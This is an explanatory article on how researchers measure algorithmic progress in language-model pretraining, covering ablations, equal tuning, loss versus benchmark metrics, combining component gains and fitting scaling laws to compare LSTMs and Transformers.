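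The 30× is also far more than the 3.7× that Patel and Han found for recipes at a similar scale. The speedrun includes newer methods, and the two experiments use different measures of performance. Contestants also tune everything for one small model, while developers like Ai2 choose recipes that have to work for much larger ones. A small experiment on a published recipe doesn't measure how well the recipe works at those larger scales.

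| Experiment | What changed | Measure of performance | Total gain | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image-recognition models, 2012–2019 | AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet | 44× | 1.7× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes, 2019–2025 | OLMES score | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Patel and Han | Data, 2019–2025 | OLMES score | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Patel and Han | Recipes and data, 2019–2025 | OLMES score | About 15× | 1.57× |
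| NanoGPT speedrun | Recipes, with GPT-2 (2019) as the starting point, to 2026 | Loss of 3.28 on FineWeb | About 30× | 1.6× |

Three of the yearly rates fall between 1.57× and 1.7×, but they measure different things. One is for images, one includes the effect of better data, and one excludes it.

Contestants win by reducing training time, whereas the trend measures training compute in operations. A faster program can perform the same operations in less time, so a competition could in principle produce records without reducing compute. Gundlach asked AI models to estimate the number of operations behind each record and found that it fell almost as fast as the training time. Everything else made training only about 1.1× faster over the whole competition.

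The starting code was already highly optimised, however, so this is weak evidence about earlier years. Training GPT-2 XL, the largest version, cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000 in 2019. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, whose code was the speedrun's starting point, reproduced it for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware and about 3 to fewer operations, which leaves a little over 2 for better use of the chips. Some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four, so the true gain from better use of the chips could be much larger or close to zero.

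Some speedrun tricks work at only one model size, such as a learning-rate adjustment that happens to help at 124 million parameters. The competition's founder, Keller Jordan, has warned that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. Most seem to work on at least somewhat larger models. Progress on a second track, for a model of about 350 million parameters, came mainly from innovations first used on the smaller model, and gains at 1.5 billion parameters look similar or slightly smaller. An experimenter who uses competition records should retrain with both the starting and ending recipes at another model size before treating the gain as general. Loading data and warming up the software also take up a larger share of the time as runs get shorter, so counting operations is even more important for later records than for earlier ones.

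### Tuning old and new methods equally

The simplest way to keep a badly tuned old method from inflating the gain is to put the same effort into tuning both methods. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. At each of 11 model sizes, they tried eight learning rates, each about 1.8 times the one before, in short runs that used 5% of the normal amount of text. They fitted a parabola to the resulting losses, took its lowest point as the best rate for that size, and fitted a formula for how the best rate changes with size. This takes little compute, but the best rate for a short run isn't always the best for a full one. Such an error would distort the comparison only if it affected the architectures differently.

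Patel and Han tuned most of their recipes in a similar way but used Ai2's published learning rates for OLMo-2. Ai2 had chosen these with small models of the right size, so OLMo-2, the newest recipe, may have been tuned more carefully than the older ones. Patel and Han checked at one budget that the rates for all recipes were close to optimal.

Settings other than the learning rate also matter. Gundlach and colleagues took most of their LSTM's settings from a strong 2017 recipe. That recipe included dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to stop it from memorising a small dataset. Removing dropout lowered the best loss for one small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9. The LSTM's fitted scaling law implies that closing this gap would otherwise take roughly eight times as much compute, though this estimate extrapolates to higher losses than the fit covers. If they had kept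 dropout, they could have credited the Transformer with a gain several times too large.

Gundlach and colleagues found SGD, an older optimiser, even harder to treat fairly. They could hardly scale up a Transformer trained with it at batch sizes above 128. Researchers long considered SGD much worse than its successor, Adam, for Transformers, but they cite later work that found only a very small gap with the right settings. Nobody can rule out that some untried combination of settings would make an old method look much better, a problem they call the burden of optimality. Few people, for example, have looked for good ways to scale LSTMs.

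The observational trend counts better tuning as algorithmic progress, because it comes from models that developers tuned with the knowledge they had at the time. Retuning an old method with modern knowledge removes that part of the gain, while using its original settings keeps it. Both choices are valid, so the best solution is to run the old method each way and report the difference separately. Some of that difference will reflect changed circumstances rather than better knowledge. For example, dropout was a sensible choice for the small datasets of its time.

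### Choosing a measure that survives a change of data

Loss can be measured precisely with little compute, but losses per token are comparable only if the models are tested on the same text, split into the same tokens. A tokenizer that cuts text into longer pieces gives the model fewer but harder predictions, so the average loss per token goes up even if the model is no worse. An experimenter can give all models the same tokenizer, as Patel and Han did, or divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. With a shared tokenizer, the experiment can't measure any gain from better tokenizers. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that gain at about 1.7×, based on earlier work, but consider the figure highly uncertain.

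A change of training data causes a harder problem. An experimenter can test all models on one fixed text, but this favours models trained on text that resembles it. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses a current example. OpenAI published the losses of 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. The losses fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The fixed test makes the models comparable, but a developer could lower this loss by training on more code, without improving the algorithm. The size of the fall doesn't show how much of it came from training data, better algorithms or more compute.

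Benchmark questions are closer to what people want from a model, but they are noisier and have their own biases. At 10^19 FLOP, the recipe for NeoX, a later model than GPT-2, scored worse on OLMES than GPT-2's recipe but had a lower loss on unseen text from a filtered web corpus. The choice of measure can therefore determine whether a change counts as progress. Karpathy's work on GPT-2 has a similar weakness. With a newer corpus, he matched GPT-2 XL's score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, using between a quarter and a third of the training tokens. He matched GPT-2 Small's score with about a tenth. Gundlach points out that the newer corpus may be closer to what HellaSwag tests, and that the original models probably saw the same text many times.

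When only the recipe changes, loss on a fixed corpus is the better metric because it is less noisy and matches the 2024 trend fit. When the data changes, several unrelated benchmarks are safer than one. Patel and Han expect that coding or problem-solving tests would have given very different numbers, because different data improves scores on them.

### Testing an innovation for its actual purpose

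In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) added innovations one at a time to a basic version of GPT-2, at about 50 million and 110 million parameters, and trained each model for 50,000 steps. They calculated each innovation's gain from the number of steps needed to match the basic model's final loss. If a model with an innovation never reached that loss, they used its own best loss as the target. Some innovations have purposes that training loss doesn't capture.

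| Innovation added | Loss, 50 million | Gain, 50 million | Loss, 110 million | Gain, 110 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.799 | 1.00× | 3.542 | 1.00× |
| Multi-query attention | 3.846 | 0.67× | 3.535 | 0.93× |
| Sparse attention | 3.886 | 0.52× | 3.418 | 0.96× |
| FlashAttention | 3.794 | 1.06× | 3.532 | 1.00× |
| Layer normalisation | 3.725 | 1.84× | 3.498 | 1.42× |
| Rotary position encoding | 3.725 | 1.87× | 3.398 | 1.35× |
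| The previous three together | 3.656 | 3.48× | 3.287 | 1.80× |

Multi-query attention seems to make the smaller model a third less efficient, but Shazeer (2019) proposed it in *Fast Transformer Decoding* to speed up text generation, not to lower the loss. When a Transformer generates text, it has to reload stored information about all the previous tokens for every new one, and this takes longer than the arithmetic. The model normally stores a separate set of this information for each of its attention heads, the parts that look back at earlier tokens. In multi-query attention, all heads share one set, which makes generation faster but slightly reduces quality. Sanderson and colleagues themselves report Shazeer's finding that the time taken by the generating part of the model fell from 46 to 3.8 microseconds per token, while training time hardly changed. Their experiment measured the effect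 of multi-query attention on the loss, but not on generation speed.

Josephson (2025), a co-author of the study, used this result in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* to present multi-query attention as a prime example of an innovation that helps little in small models and much more in large ones. Josephson concluded that the largest advances had needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A critic replied in a published response that the experiment couldn't support this because it never tested inference, the use of a model after training. The memory that multi-query attention saves at any scale is also easy to calculate without an experiment. The critic added that multi-query attention, the Transformer and mixture-of-experts (a design that uses only part of the model for each token) all first appeared in experiments of around 10^19 FLOP or less. The study's own figures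 support this for the Transformer, whose original base version took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP.

The critic is right that a smaller penalty for multi-query attention at 110 million parameters is not a benefit that grows with scale. The version of the study with the results above also tests sparse attention, but that test has a similar flaw. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens, which saves operations, especially in long texts. Sanderson and colleagues count training steps and treat every step as using the same amount of compute, so their measure excludes this saving.

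The figures for the larger model are also inconsistent. Multi-query and sparse attention both reached a lower loss than the basic model, so by the study's definition their gains should be at least 1×, not 0.93× and 0.96×. Either the losses or the gains must be wrong. If the losses are right, sparse attention went from clearly harmful to clearly helpful as the model grew, which would be stronger evidence of scale dependence than the study reports. Until someone resolves the inconsistency, neither result is a sound basis for a correction.

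To correct a trend in training compute, an experimenter should leave multi-query attention out of the total rather than count it as a loss. FlashAttention performs essentially the same calculation while moving less data inside the chip, so its gain measured in FLOP is close to 1×. In the same experiment, it cut training time from 106 to 83 minutes for the smaller model and from 484 to 320 minutes for the larger one. These savings belong in an estimate of cost or time, not FLOP.

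The experiment also has to test innovations under conditions where they can help. Gundlach and colleagues trained their models on sequences of only 128 tokens, which is too short to show most of the benefit of methods that help with long texts. Other innovations mainly keep large training runs from breaking down, and Patel and Han suspect that this was the main contribution of better recipes in the period they studied. Small runs rarely break down, so they show little benefit from such innovations.

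Some components are indispensable even in a small model. When Hernandez and Brown tried to train ShuffleNet, one of the most efficient image classifiers in their study, without batch normalisation, which keeps the signals inside a network in a stable range, the model didn't learn at all. They suspected that more carefully chosen starting values would have fixed it. Without such a fix, no amount of extra compute can replace the missing component, so its compute-equivalent gain is undefined. An experimenter who discards these runs as failures will leave some of the most important components out of the total.

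## Adding up the measured gains

The total of less than 100× combines one measured gain with three from other researchers' work. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of 7.9× between an LSTM and a modern Transformer. They multiplied this by 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better tokenizers, which gives 75.8×. The 7.9× is much smaller than their tests of individual components suggest.

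### From training curves to component gains

Gundlach and colleagues started with a modern Transformer of 3.6 million parameters and reverted one component at a time. They trained each version on 20 tokens per parameter, which takes about 1.6 × 10^15 FLOP. Each run gave a curve of loss against compute. From these curves, they calculated a component's gain by dividing the compute at which the reverted version reached a loss of 5.3 by the compute at which the modern version did.

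They chose 5.3 because it was the lowest loss that every version could reach. A model with that loss is weak even for a small experiment. NanoGPT speedrun contestants have to reach 3.28, although on different text.

| New component | What it does | Older version | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation | It uses one part of a layer's signal to control how much of another part passes through. | GeLU | 1.17× |
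| Rotary encoding | It marks a token's position by rotating its internal vectors, so attention can depend on the distance between tokens. | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
| Normalisation before each block | It rescales the signal before a block of the network processes it, which makes training more stable. | Normalisation after each block | 1.87× |
| RMSNorm | It simplifies the rescaling by no longer subtracting the average. | Layer normalisation | 1.09× |
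| AdamW optimiser | It adapts the step size separately for each parameter. | SGD | 1.67× |
| Cosine learning-rate schedule | It lowers the learning rate along a smooth curve after a short warm-up. | Two other schedules | Under 1.05× |

The SwiGLU figure already accounts for SwiGLU's extra parameters. The rotary figure probably depends on sequence length, and other estimates range from 1.1× to 1.7×.

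### Why the gains do not multiply

If the components were independent, their gains would multiply. Apart from the optimiser, the table covers four changes to the original 2017 Transformer: the activation function, the position encoding, the normalisation (its placement and type) and the schedule. Multiplying their gains gives 3.55×, assuming a gain of about 3% for the schedule. Gundlach and colleagues then reverted all four at once to make a "Retro Transformer". The modern Transformer's gain over it was only 1.33×.

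The prediction is also too high over the longer period. Multiplying the four gains by the measured gain from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer gives 21.7×, but the measured gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer was 7.9×. Both predictions are about 2.7 times too high because they include the same four multiplied gains, so the longer comparison adds no new evidence.

Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the parts of each recipe suit one another. They liken reverting one component to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform far worse than it did in a Model T. A made-up example with two components shows how such a mismatch would inflate the measured gains.

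| Normalisation | Position encoding | Compute to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| New | New | 100 |
| Old | New | 200 |
| New | Old | 150 |
| Old | Old | 200 |

Reverting the normalisation alone in the new recipe doubles the compute needed, and reverting the encoding alone raises it by half. Multiplying these two gains gives 3×, but the true gain from the old recipe to the new one is 2×. Starting from the old recipe instead underestimates the gain. Adding the new normalisation alone gives 1.33×, and adding the new encoding alone gives no gain, so the product is 1.33×.

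If the parts of a recipe suit one another, multiplying the separate gains from components added to an old recipe should underestimate their joint gain. When Sanderson and colleagues added three components to their smaller GPT-2 model, the separate gains multiplied to 3.65×, and the measured joint gain was 3.48×. In the larger model, the figures were 1.92× and 1.80×. Both products are slightly too high, so the predicted pattern doesn't appear. However, only rotary encoding appears in both experiments in a similar form, so this doesn't refute the explanation.

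Gains can also fail to carry over from one architecture to another. Adam, AdamW's predecessor, makes Transformers more efficient, but most of the best LSTMs used plain SGD or RMSProp instead, so the 1.67× gain for AdamW may not apply to an LSTM.

### How much of the shortfall comes from measurement

The component gains behind the 3.55× come from single training curves at one model size, whereas the 1.33× comes from scaling laws fitted to models of many sizes, so each recipe is compared at its best size for every budget. Gundlach and colleagues report in a footnote that, when measured from single curves, the modern Transformer's gain is 2.7× over the Retro Transformer and 5.9× over the LSTM.

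On this more consistent comparison, the prediction of 3.55× is too high by a factor of only about 1.3. Overestimating each of the four gains by 7% would be enough to cause this error.

Imperfect tuning could easily produce errors of this size. Gundlach and colleagues tried three learning rates for each reverted component, and more if the default wasn't the best. They tuned the whole recipes more thoroughly. When they reverted a component, they kept most other settings from the modern recipe, and those settings may not suit an older component.

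Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) show how much tuning can matter in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, which compares 11 optimisers on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. Changing only the learning rate in a widely used recipe made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Even similar optimisers needed different settings. The best weight decay, which controls how strongly training shrinks the parameters, was about 0.6 for the Lion optimiser and 0.1 for AdamW. Earlier papers had claimed that newer optimisers were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, but none was more than 1.4 times as fast once Wen and colleagues had tuned AdamW properly.

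The choice of threshold matters less, at least for the fitted scaling laws. The modern and Retro Transformers have almost the same scaling exponent (0.093 and 0.089), so moving the threshold far enough to require ten times the compute would change the gain by only about 10%.

Applying the threshold to single curves may make the measured gains too small. The modern version passes 5.3 partway through its run, while its learning rate is still fairly high, and a shorter run designed to end there would probably need less compute. Wen and colleagues found that the curves of different optimisers can cross several times as the learning rate falls, so a comparison partway through training can even favour the wrong optimiser.

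The components may well interact, but these results are only weak evidence that they do. The estimate of the total gain is more reliable than the estimates of each component's share. Using single curves instead of fitted scaling laws lowers the total by about a quarter, from 7.9× to 5.9×, but it lowers the part due to the move from the LSTM to the Retro Transformer from about 6× to 2.2×.

The total also leaves out the 1.67× gain from AdamW, because both the LSTM and the Retro Transformer already used it. Including it would raise the total from 75.8× to about 127×, so the claim of "less than 100×" depends on this choice. Leaving it out seems reasonable because Gundlach and colleagues turned off momentum in the LSTM's AdamW, which makes it very similar to RMSProp, an optimizer from 2012. The trend is more than 170 times larger than even the 127× total.

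### Gains taken from other work

The remaining factor of 9.6 doesn't come from experiments at the same scale, or even from the same kind of measurement.

**Mixture-of-experts (2×).** Gundlach and colleagues treat 2× as an upper limit. The controlled comparisons they cite range from well below 2× to about 2×. Sanderson and colleagues estimate 7× to 11× from published results. The 11× compares the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so it also includes every other difference between the two models, such as their data. Using it would count some gains twice. The 7× comes from a better-matched comparison between a mixture-of-experts model and an ordinary one that used the same compute per token.

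A single number may not be appropriate, because *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025) reports that the advantage over ordinary models grows with the compute budget. If so, 2× is probably too high for a model trained with about 10^15 FLOP.

The 3× figure for better data comes from a study in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. That is the spread between datasets, not the improvement from 2012 to 2023. The study's own new dataset was about 10 times as efficient, but it came out after that period, in 2024.

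Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, later suggested a gain of 2× to 4× from data quality since GPT-2. The gain of about 10× implied by Karpathy's GPT-2 Small result also reflects a better balance between model size and data, so a researcher who uses the 10× and adds that balance as a separate algorithmic gain would count it twice. Patel and Han's 12.0× would probably also be too high, because the gains from data and recipes overlap.

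**Tokenizers (1.6×).** This is the weakest of the three. It comes from *Tokenizer Choice For LLM Training* (2023), in which Ali, Fromm and colleagues trained models of 2.6 billion parameters with 24 different tokenizers. They found that a poor choice could raise training costs by up to 68%, but that figure is for English tokenizers used on other languages. Such a tokenizer splits German or French words into many more pieces, so the model has to process more tokens for the same text. On English text, even a multilingual tokenizer was only slightly worse than an English one.

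*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* makes the same objection, citing a comparison in which a recent tokenizer compressed text only 0% to 15% better than GPT-2's. Early language models split text into whole words or single characters. Replacing those methods may have brought a larger gain, but Ali and colleagues didn't measure it. Gundlach and colleagues say in an appendix that they leave tokenizers out of their main totals because of the uncertainty, but the 75.8× figure includes them. Without tokenizers, it would be about 47×.

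The table below shows how much the total depends on these choices.

| | Measured gain | Mixture-of-experts | Data | Tokenizers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5.9× | 1× | 2× | 1× | About 12× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 7.9× | 2× | 3× | 1.6× | 75.8× |
| High | 7.9× | 7× | 12× | 1.7× | About 1,100× |

The high total is meant to be generous, because it applies results from much larger models to a tiny one and ignores the overlap between data and recipes. Even so, it is about 20 times smaller than the trend's central estimate of 22,000×. The finding that the measured gains fall short of that estimate is therefore fairly secure at this scale, but the finding that they total "less than 100×" is not. None of these totals includes innovations that the ablations missed.

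### Measuring the total before dividing it

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by measuring the whole gain first and using ablations only to divide it.

1. Define the full old and new recipes. Include the tokenizer and the data if the trend includes them, and use a measure of performance that stays comparable when they change.
2. Train both recipes at several model sizes, with equal effort on tuning, and plan each run to end near the target. The ratio of the compute they need is the total.
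3. Revert each component of the new recipe separately, then add each new component separately to the old recipe. Use the same target and the same kind of curve as for the total.
4. Multiply the gains from the reversions, then multiply the gains from the additions. If both products match the total, the components are close to independent. If they differ, the total should lie between them. In the invented example the products are 3× and 1.33×, and the square root of 3 × 1.33 is 2, the true gain. This works exactly when components interact only in pairs.
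5. Divide the total in proportion to the logarithms of the component gains, so that the parts multiply back to the total.
6. Report any gain taken from other work on a separate line, with its own range.

Applied to the four changes since 2017, step 5 gives the following results.

| Change | Gain when reverted alone | Share of 1.33× | Share of 2.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU | 1.17× | 1.04× | 1.13× |
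| Rotary encoding | 1.44× | 1.09× | 1.33× |
| Normalisation, placement and type | 2.04× | 1.17× | 1.75× |
| Schedule | About 1.03× | 1.01× | 1.03× |
| Product | 3.55× | 1.33× | 2.7× |

The proportional rule is a convention that assumes every component loses the same fraction of its logarithmic gain, which would be wrong if only two of them interact. A fairer division requires testing all 16 combinations of old and new components. The experimenter can then average the logarithm of each component's gain over the 24 possible orders of making the four changes. With three learning rates per combination, this would take 48 runs. At 3.6 million parameters, the runs would use about 7.5 × 10^16 FLOP in total, less than 1% of the compute for one of Patel and Han's largest runs.

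## Testing whether a gain changes with scale

The 7.9× gain from the LSTM to the modern Transformer applies at a loss of 5.3, which the Transformer reaches with only about 10^15 FLOP. The gain could be very different for a model trained with a million times more compute. A simple check is to measure the gain at two compute budgets, as Sanderson and colleagues do. They call an innovation compute-independent if it helps about equally at both. Two measurements can show that a gain changes with compute, but predicting the gain at a third budget requires fitting a curve for each algorithm.

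### Fitting a curve to each algorithm's best results

A model that is too large or too small for its compute budget wastes compute, so comparing two such models would measure that waste as well as the difference between the algorithms. The experimenter therefore trains models of many sizes with each algorithm and keeps only each algorithm's lowest loss at each budget.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways to find these lowest losses. The first is to record the loss throughout every run, then pick the run with the lowest loss at each of many budgets. The chosen points form the lower envelope of the training curves. The second is to train models of several sizes to each of a few fixed budgets, then fit a parabola to the final losses at each budget. The bottom of the parabola gives the best size and its loss.

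The envelope takes less compute because every run supplies many points, but points from the middle of a run, before the learning rate has fallen, make a model look worse than it is. Hoffmann and colleagues reduced this problem by training each model size with four schedule lengths. All the points on their envelope came from the last 15% of a run.

*Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) applies both methods to the same runs and rightly treats agreement between them as a sensitivity check, not independent confirmation.

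The next step is to subtract the irreducible loss E and fit a straight line on logarithmic axes:

log(L − E) = log A − a × log C

The slope gives the exponent a, and the height gives the coefficient A. Both algorithms should have the same E, because it is a property of the text. Giving one algorithm a higher E would make its line look steeper. Research on speech provides some evidence for a shared value. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that LSTMs and Transformers trained to predict audio both levelled off towards a loss of 0.306.

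### Turning two curves into a gain

Suppose the old algorithm's excess loss is A₁C^(−a₁) and the new algorithm's is A₂C^(−a₂). If the new algorithm has compute C, the old one needs some larger amount C′ to match it:

A₁ × C′^(−a₁) = A₂ × C^(−a₂)

Solving for C′ gives

C′ = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁)

The gain is C′ divided by C:

**gain = (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₁) × C^(a₂/a₁ − 1)**

Only the second factor depends on scale. If the exponents are equal, the second factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every budget. If the new algorithm has the larger exponent, the gain grows by a fixed factor with every tenfold increase in compute.

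If C is the old algorithm's compute instead, the gain is (A₁/A₂)^(1/a₂) × C^(1 − a₁/a₂). Both formulas describe the same two lines, but for a given C they compare the lines at different losses, so anyone reporting a gain that depends on scale needs to specify which algorithm's compute C refers to.

### The LSTM and Transformer runs

Gundlach and colleagues fitted such curves for an LSTM, a 2017-style Transformer (the "Retro Transformer") and a modern Transformer. The Transformers had 1.6 to 29 million parameters. The LSTMs had 1.6 to 20.5 million, with a few extra sizes to cover a similar range of compute. The researchers trained all the models on C4, a public web corpus, with the same tokenizer, and tuned the learning rate separately for each architecture. The LSTM had one layer. A two-layer version did worse at every scale and had a smaller exponent, so using one layer did not handicap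 the LSTM.

Gundlach and colleagues set the irreducible loss at 1.9 for all three architectures. When they fitted it separately for each one, it came out close to 1.9 every time. Other researchers' estimates on similar text range from about 1.7 to 2.0.

| Algorithm | Exponent a | Coefficient A | Variation explained by the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | 39.7 | 98.0% |
| 2017-style Transformer | 0.089 | 74.9 | 99.8% |
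| Modern Transformer | 0.093 | 86.2 | 99.9% |

The large difference is between the LSTM and both Transformers. The modern Transformer's gain over the LSTM grows from 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 to 29× at a loss of 4.4. Changing the optimiser from SGD to AdamW made little difference to the modern Transformer's exponent.

The 95% intervals on the exponents are at most ±0.001, but they cover only the scatter of points around each line. Gundlach and colleagues expect tuning, the irreducible loss and the data to matter more. The LSTM's exponent is also fitted to only a roughly tenfold range of compute, because the fits use only points from 10^16 FLOP upwards and the largest LSTM, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, took about 10^17 FLOP by the usual approximation. By the published fit, an LSTM would need about 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, so the 29× figure appears to depend on extending the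 LSTM's line beyond its largest run.

Poor tuning could explain the LSTM's lower fitted exponent, but only if it mainly affected the largest models. If the true exponent were 0.089, the LSTM's excess loss would fall about 5% further over a tenfold increase in compute than the fit predicts. The largest LSTMs would then have to be about 0.15 worse in loss than properly tuned ones, with no such error in the smallest. That is possible, given how little work there has been on scaling LSTMs, but it is a large error after a dedicated search for learning rates. The difference between the two Transformers is much less certain, because an error of about 1% in excess loss at one end of the range would be enough to produce it.

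The length of the training runs could affect the slopes. Gundlach and colleagues chose 40 tokens per parameter, twice the common ratio, so that no run would stop before it reached the envelope. Hoffmann and colleagues' finding about the middle of runs suggests that training for too long makes every point on the envelope somewhat too high, although Gundlach and colleagues reason that it can't change the envelope. If it raises excess loss by the same percentage at every size, it changes A but not a.

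The other feature is the large vocabulary. Each model stores a table with a vector for each of 50,257 tokens. This table accounts for about 19 million of the largest LSTM's 20.5 million parameters, but less than half of the largest Transformer's. Making the LSTM bigger mostly meant making the table bigger. A much larger LSTM, with most of its parameters in the recurrent layers, might not follow the same trend.

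### Why earlier studies found equal exponents

Several earlier experiments found that better algorithms lower the curve without making it steeper. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues trained LSTMs and recurrent highway networks, a related design, on increasing amounts of text. The exponent, which determines how steep the curve is, was within about 1% of 0.0656 for both. For models that predict one character at a time, the exponent was 0.0936 with SGD and 0.0954 with Adam.

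In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models of about 300 million parameters on up to 512 million sentence pairs. One model was a Transformer, and another used a Transformer to read the source sentence and an LSTM to write the translation. The same scaling exponent fitted both, so the weaker architecture could match the stronger one with a constant factor more data.

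These findings conflict less with Gundlach and colleagues' results than they appear to, because Hestness and colleagues did not test Transformers and Bansal and colleagues' hybrid was half Transformer. Bansal and colleagues also say they don't know whether the result would hold for very different architectures.

More importantly, both studies measured how loss falls with data, not compute. If loss follows the formula E + A/N^α + B/D^β and the developer splits compute optimally, the loss above E falls as a power of compute, with exponent αβ/(α + β). Two architectures with the same data exponent β can therefore have different compute exponents if their parameter exponents α differ. With β = 0.28, the compute exponent is 0.154 when α = 0.34 and 0.117 when α = 0.20.

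Hestness and colleagues found the same data exponent for two-layer and four-layer LSTMs, but the best model size grew as the 0.69 power of the data for two layers and the 0.78 power for four. If both made the same number of passes over the data, compute grew as the 1.69 and 1.78 powers, so the exponents in compute differ slightly, at about 0.039 and 0.037.

Droppo and Elibol did measure compute in their speech experiment. They found exponents of 0.167 for the LSTM and 0.197 for the Transformer, and the LSTM was better at small sizes. The Transformer's gain therefore grows with compute, as in Gundlach and colleagues' result, but more slowly. A millionfold increase in compute would multiply the gain by about 12 in the speech experiment, compared with about 93 using Gundlach and colleagues' exponents for the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer.

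The difference may be due more to the old LSTM than to recurrent networks in general. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares Transformers with the xLSTM, a modern recurrent design, and finds similar exponents: 0.047 to 0.050 for the Transformer and 0.046 to 0.047 for the xLSTM. These values should be compared only with each other, because exponents from different studies also depend on the text, the tokenizer and the treatment of irreducible loss. For example, Hoffmann and colleagues' fit implies an exponent of 0.154 for a Transformer, compared with Gundlach and colleagues' 0.093.

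One likely weakness of the old LSTM is its use of context. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) tested LSTMs and Transformers on passages of 1,024 tokens. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of a passage as well as Transformers of the same size, but did worse on later ones. Gundlach and colleagues used passages of only 128 tokens, which should have helped the LSTM. But their training procedure traced the LSTM's errors back through at most 32 tokens, which may have stopped larger LSTMs from learning longer patterns.

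Theory also gives a reason to expect similar exponents among Transformers. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent from the text's statistics alone. For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, the predicted range is 0.172 to 0.198, and the measured exponents mostly fall in or near it. The prediction also works for Transformers with rotary encoding and for a Llama-style model. If the text largely determines the exponent for any Transformer, the changes between 2017 and today should mainly shift the scaling line without changing its slope, which is roughly what Gundlach and colleagues found.

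### A worked example at the compute of 2023

The notable model of 2023 in Gundlach and colleagues' calculation used 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. For the LSTM and the 2017-style Transformer, the published coefficients give

(39.7/74.9)^(1/0.067) × (1.3 × 10^22)^(0.089/0.067 − 1)

The first factor is about 0.000077 and the second is about 18 million, so the gain is about 1,400×. An LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match the Transformer. If the LSTM instead has the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the second formula applies, and the gain is only about 230×. The Transformer would need about 5.6 × 10^19 FLOP to match that LSTM.

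Gundlach and colleagues report 1,309×, which matches the first reading, although they define the gain as a function of the old algorithm's compute, which would give 230×. The first reading is still the right one to compare with the trend, because the models of 2023 were Transformers and the trend estimates how much extra compute older algorithms would have needed to match them.

The difference between 1,400× and 1,309× is within rounding error. Changing the LSTM's exponent from 0.0670 to 0.0671 lowers the result to about 1,290×. The rounded coefficients are too imprecise to be useful for small gains. At a loss of 5.3, they imply that the modern Transformer is 0.98 times as efficient as the 2017-style one, but the reported gain is 1.33×. Experimenters should publish the unrounded fits, or at least the losses at several budgets.

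In one version of the 2024 trend fit, Ho and colleagues included a separate term for the Transformer. They assumed that the Transformer lowers excess loss by the same percentage at every scale, and estimated its gain at 7.2×, with a 95% interval of 3.3× to 45.7×. On the experimental curves, the gain passes the top of that interval at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP. Ho and colleagues warned that their extrapolation ignored scale dependence, and noted that LSTMs can be more efficient than Transformers at small scales.

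### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

Developers can also use compute more efficiently without changing the architecture, by dividing it differently between parameters and data. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute (C) for a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the model would be about 5.4 times as large and train on 1.9 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow as about C^0.5, or 3.2 times each for the same increase.

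Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier model. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute part of the earlier error to Kaplan and colleagues using the same learning-rate schedule for all their models. This made training on less data look less effective than it was, which contributed to Kaplan and colleagues' conclusion that model size should grow faster than data.

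To calculate the gain, Gundlach and colleagues took Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted loss formula as the truth:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, Kaplan's rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters, trained on 43 billion tokens. The formula gives an excess loss of 0.526 for this model. With the best split between parameters and tokens, a model can reach the same loss with about 3.5 × 10^21 FLOP, so the gain is 3.7×. Repeating the calculation at other compute budgets gives a curve of gain against compute that has an unusual shape.

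| Compute with Kaplan's split (FLOP) | Gain from the best split |
|---|---|
| 10^16 | 2.6× |
| 10^19 | 1.0× |
| 10^20 | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 3.7× |
| 10^24 | 18× |

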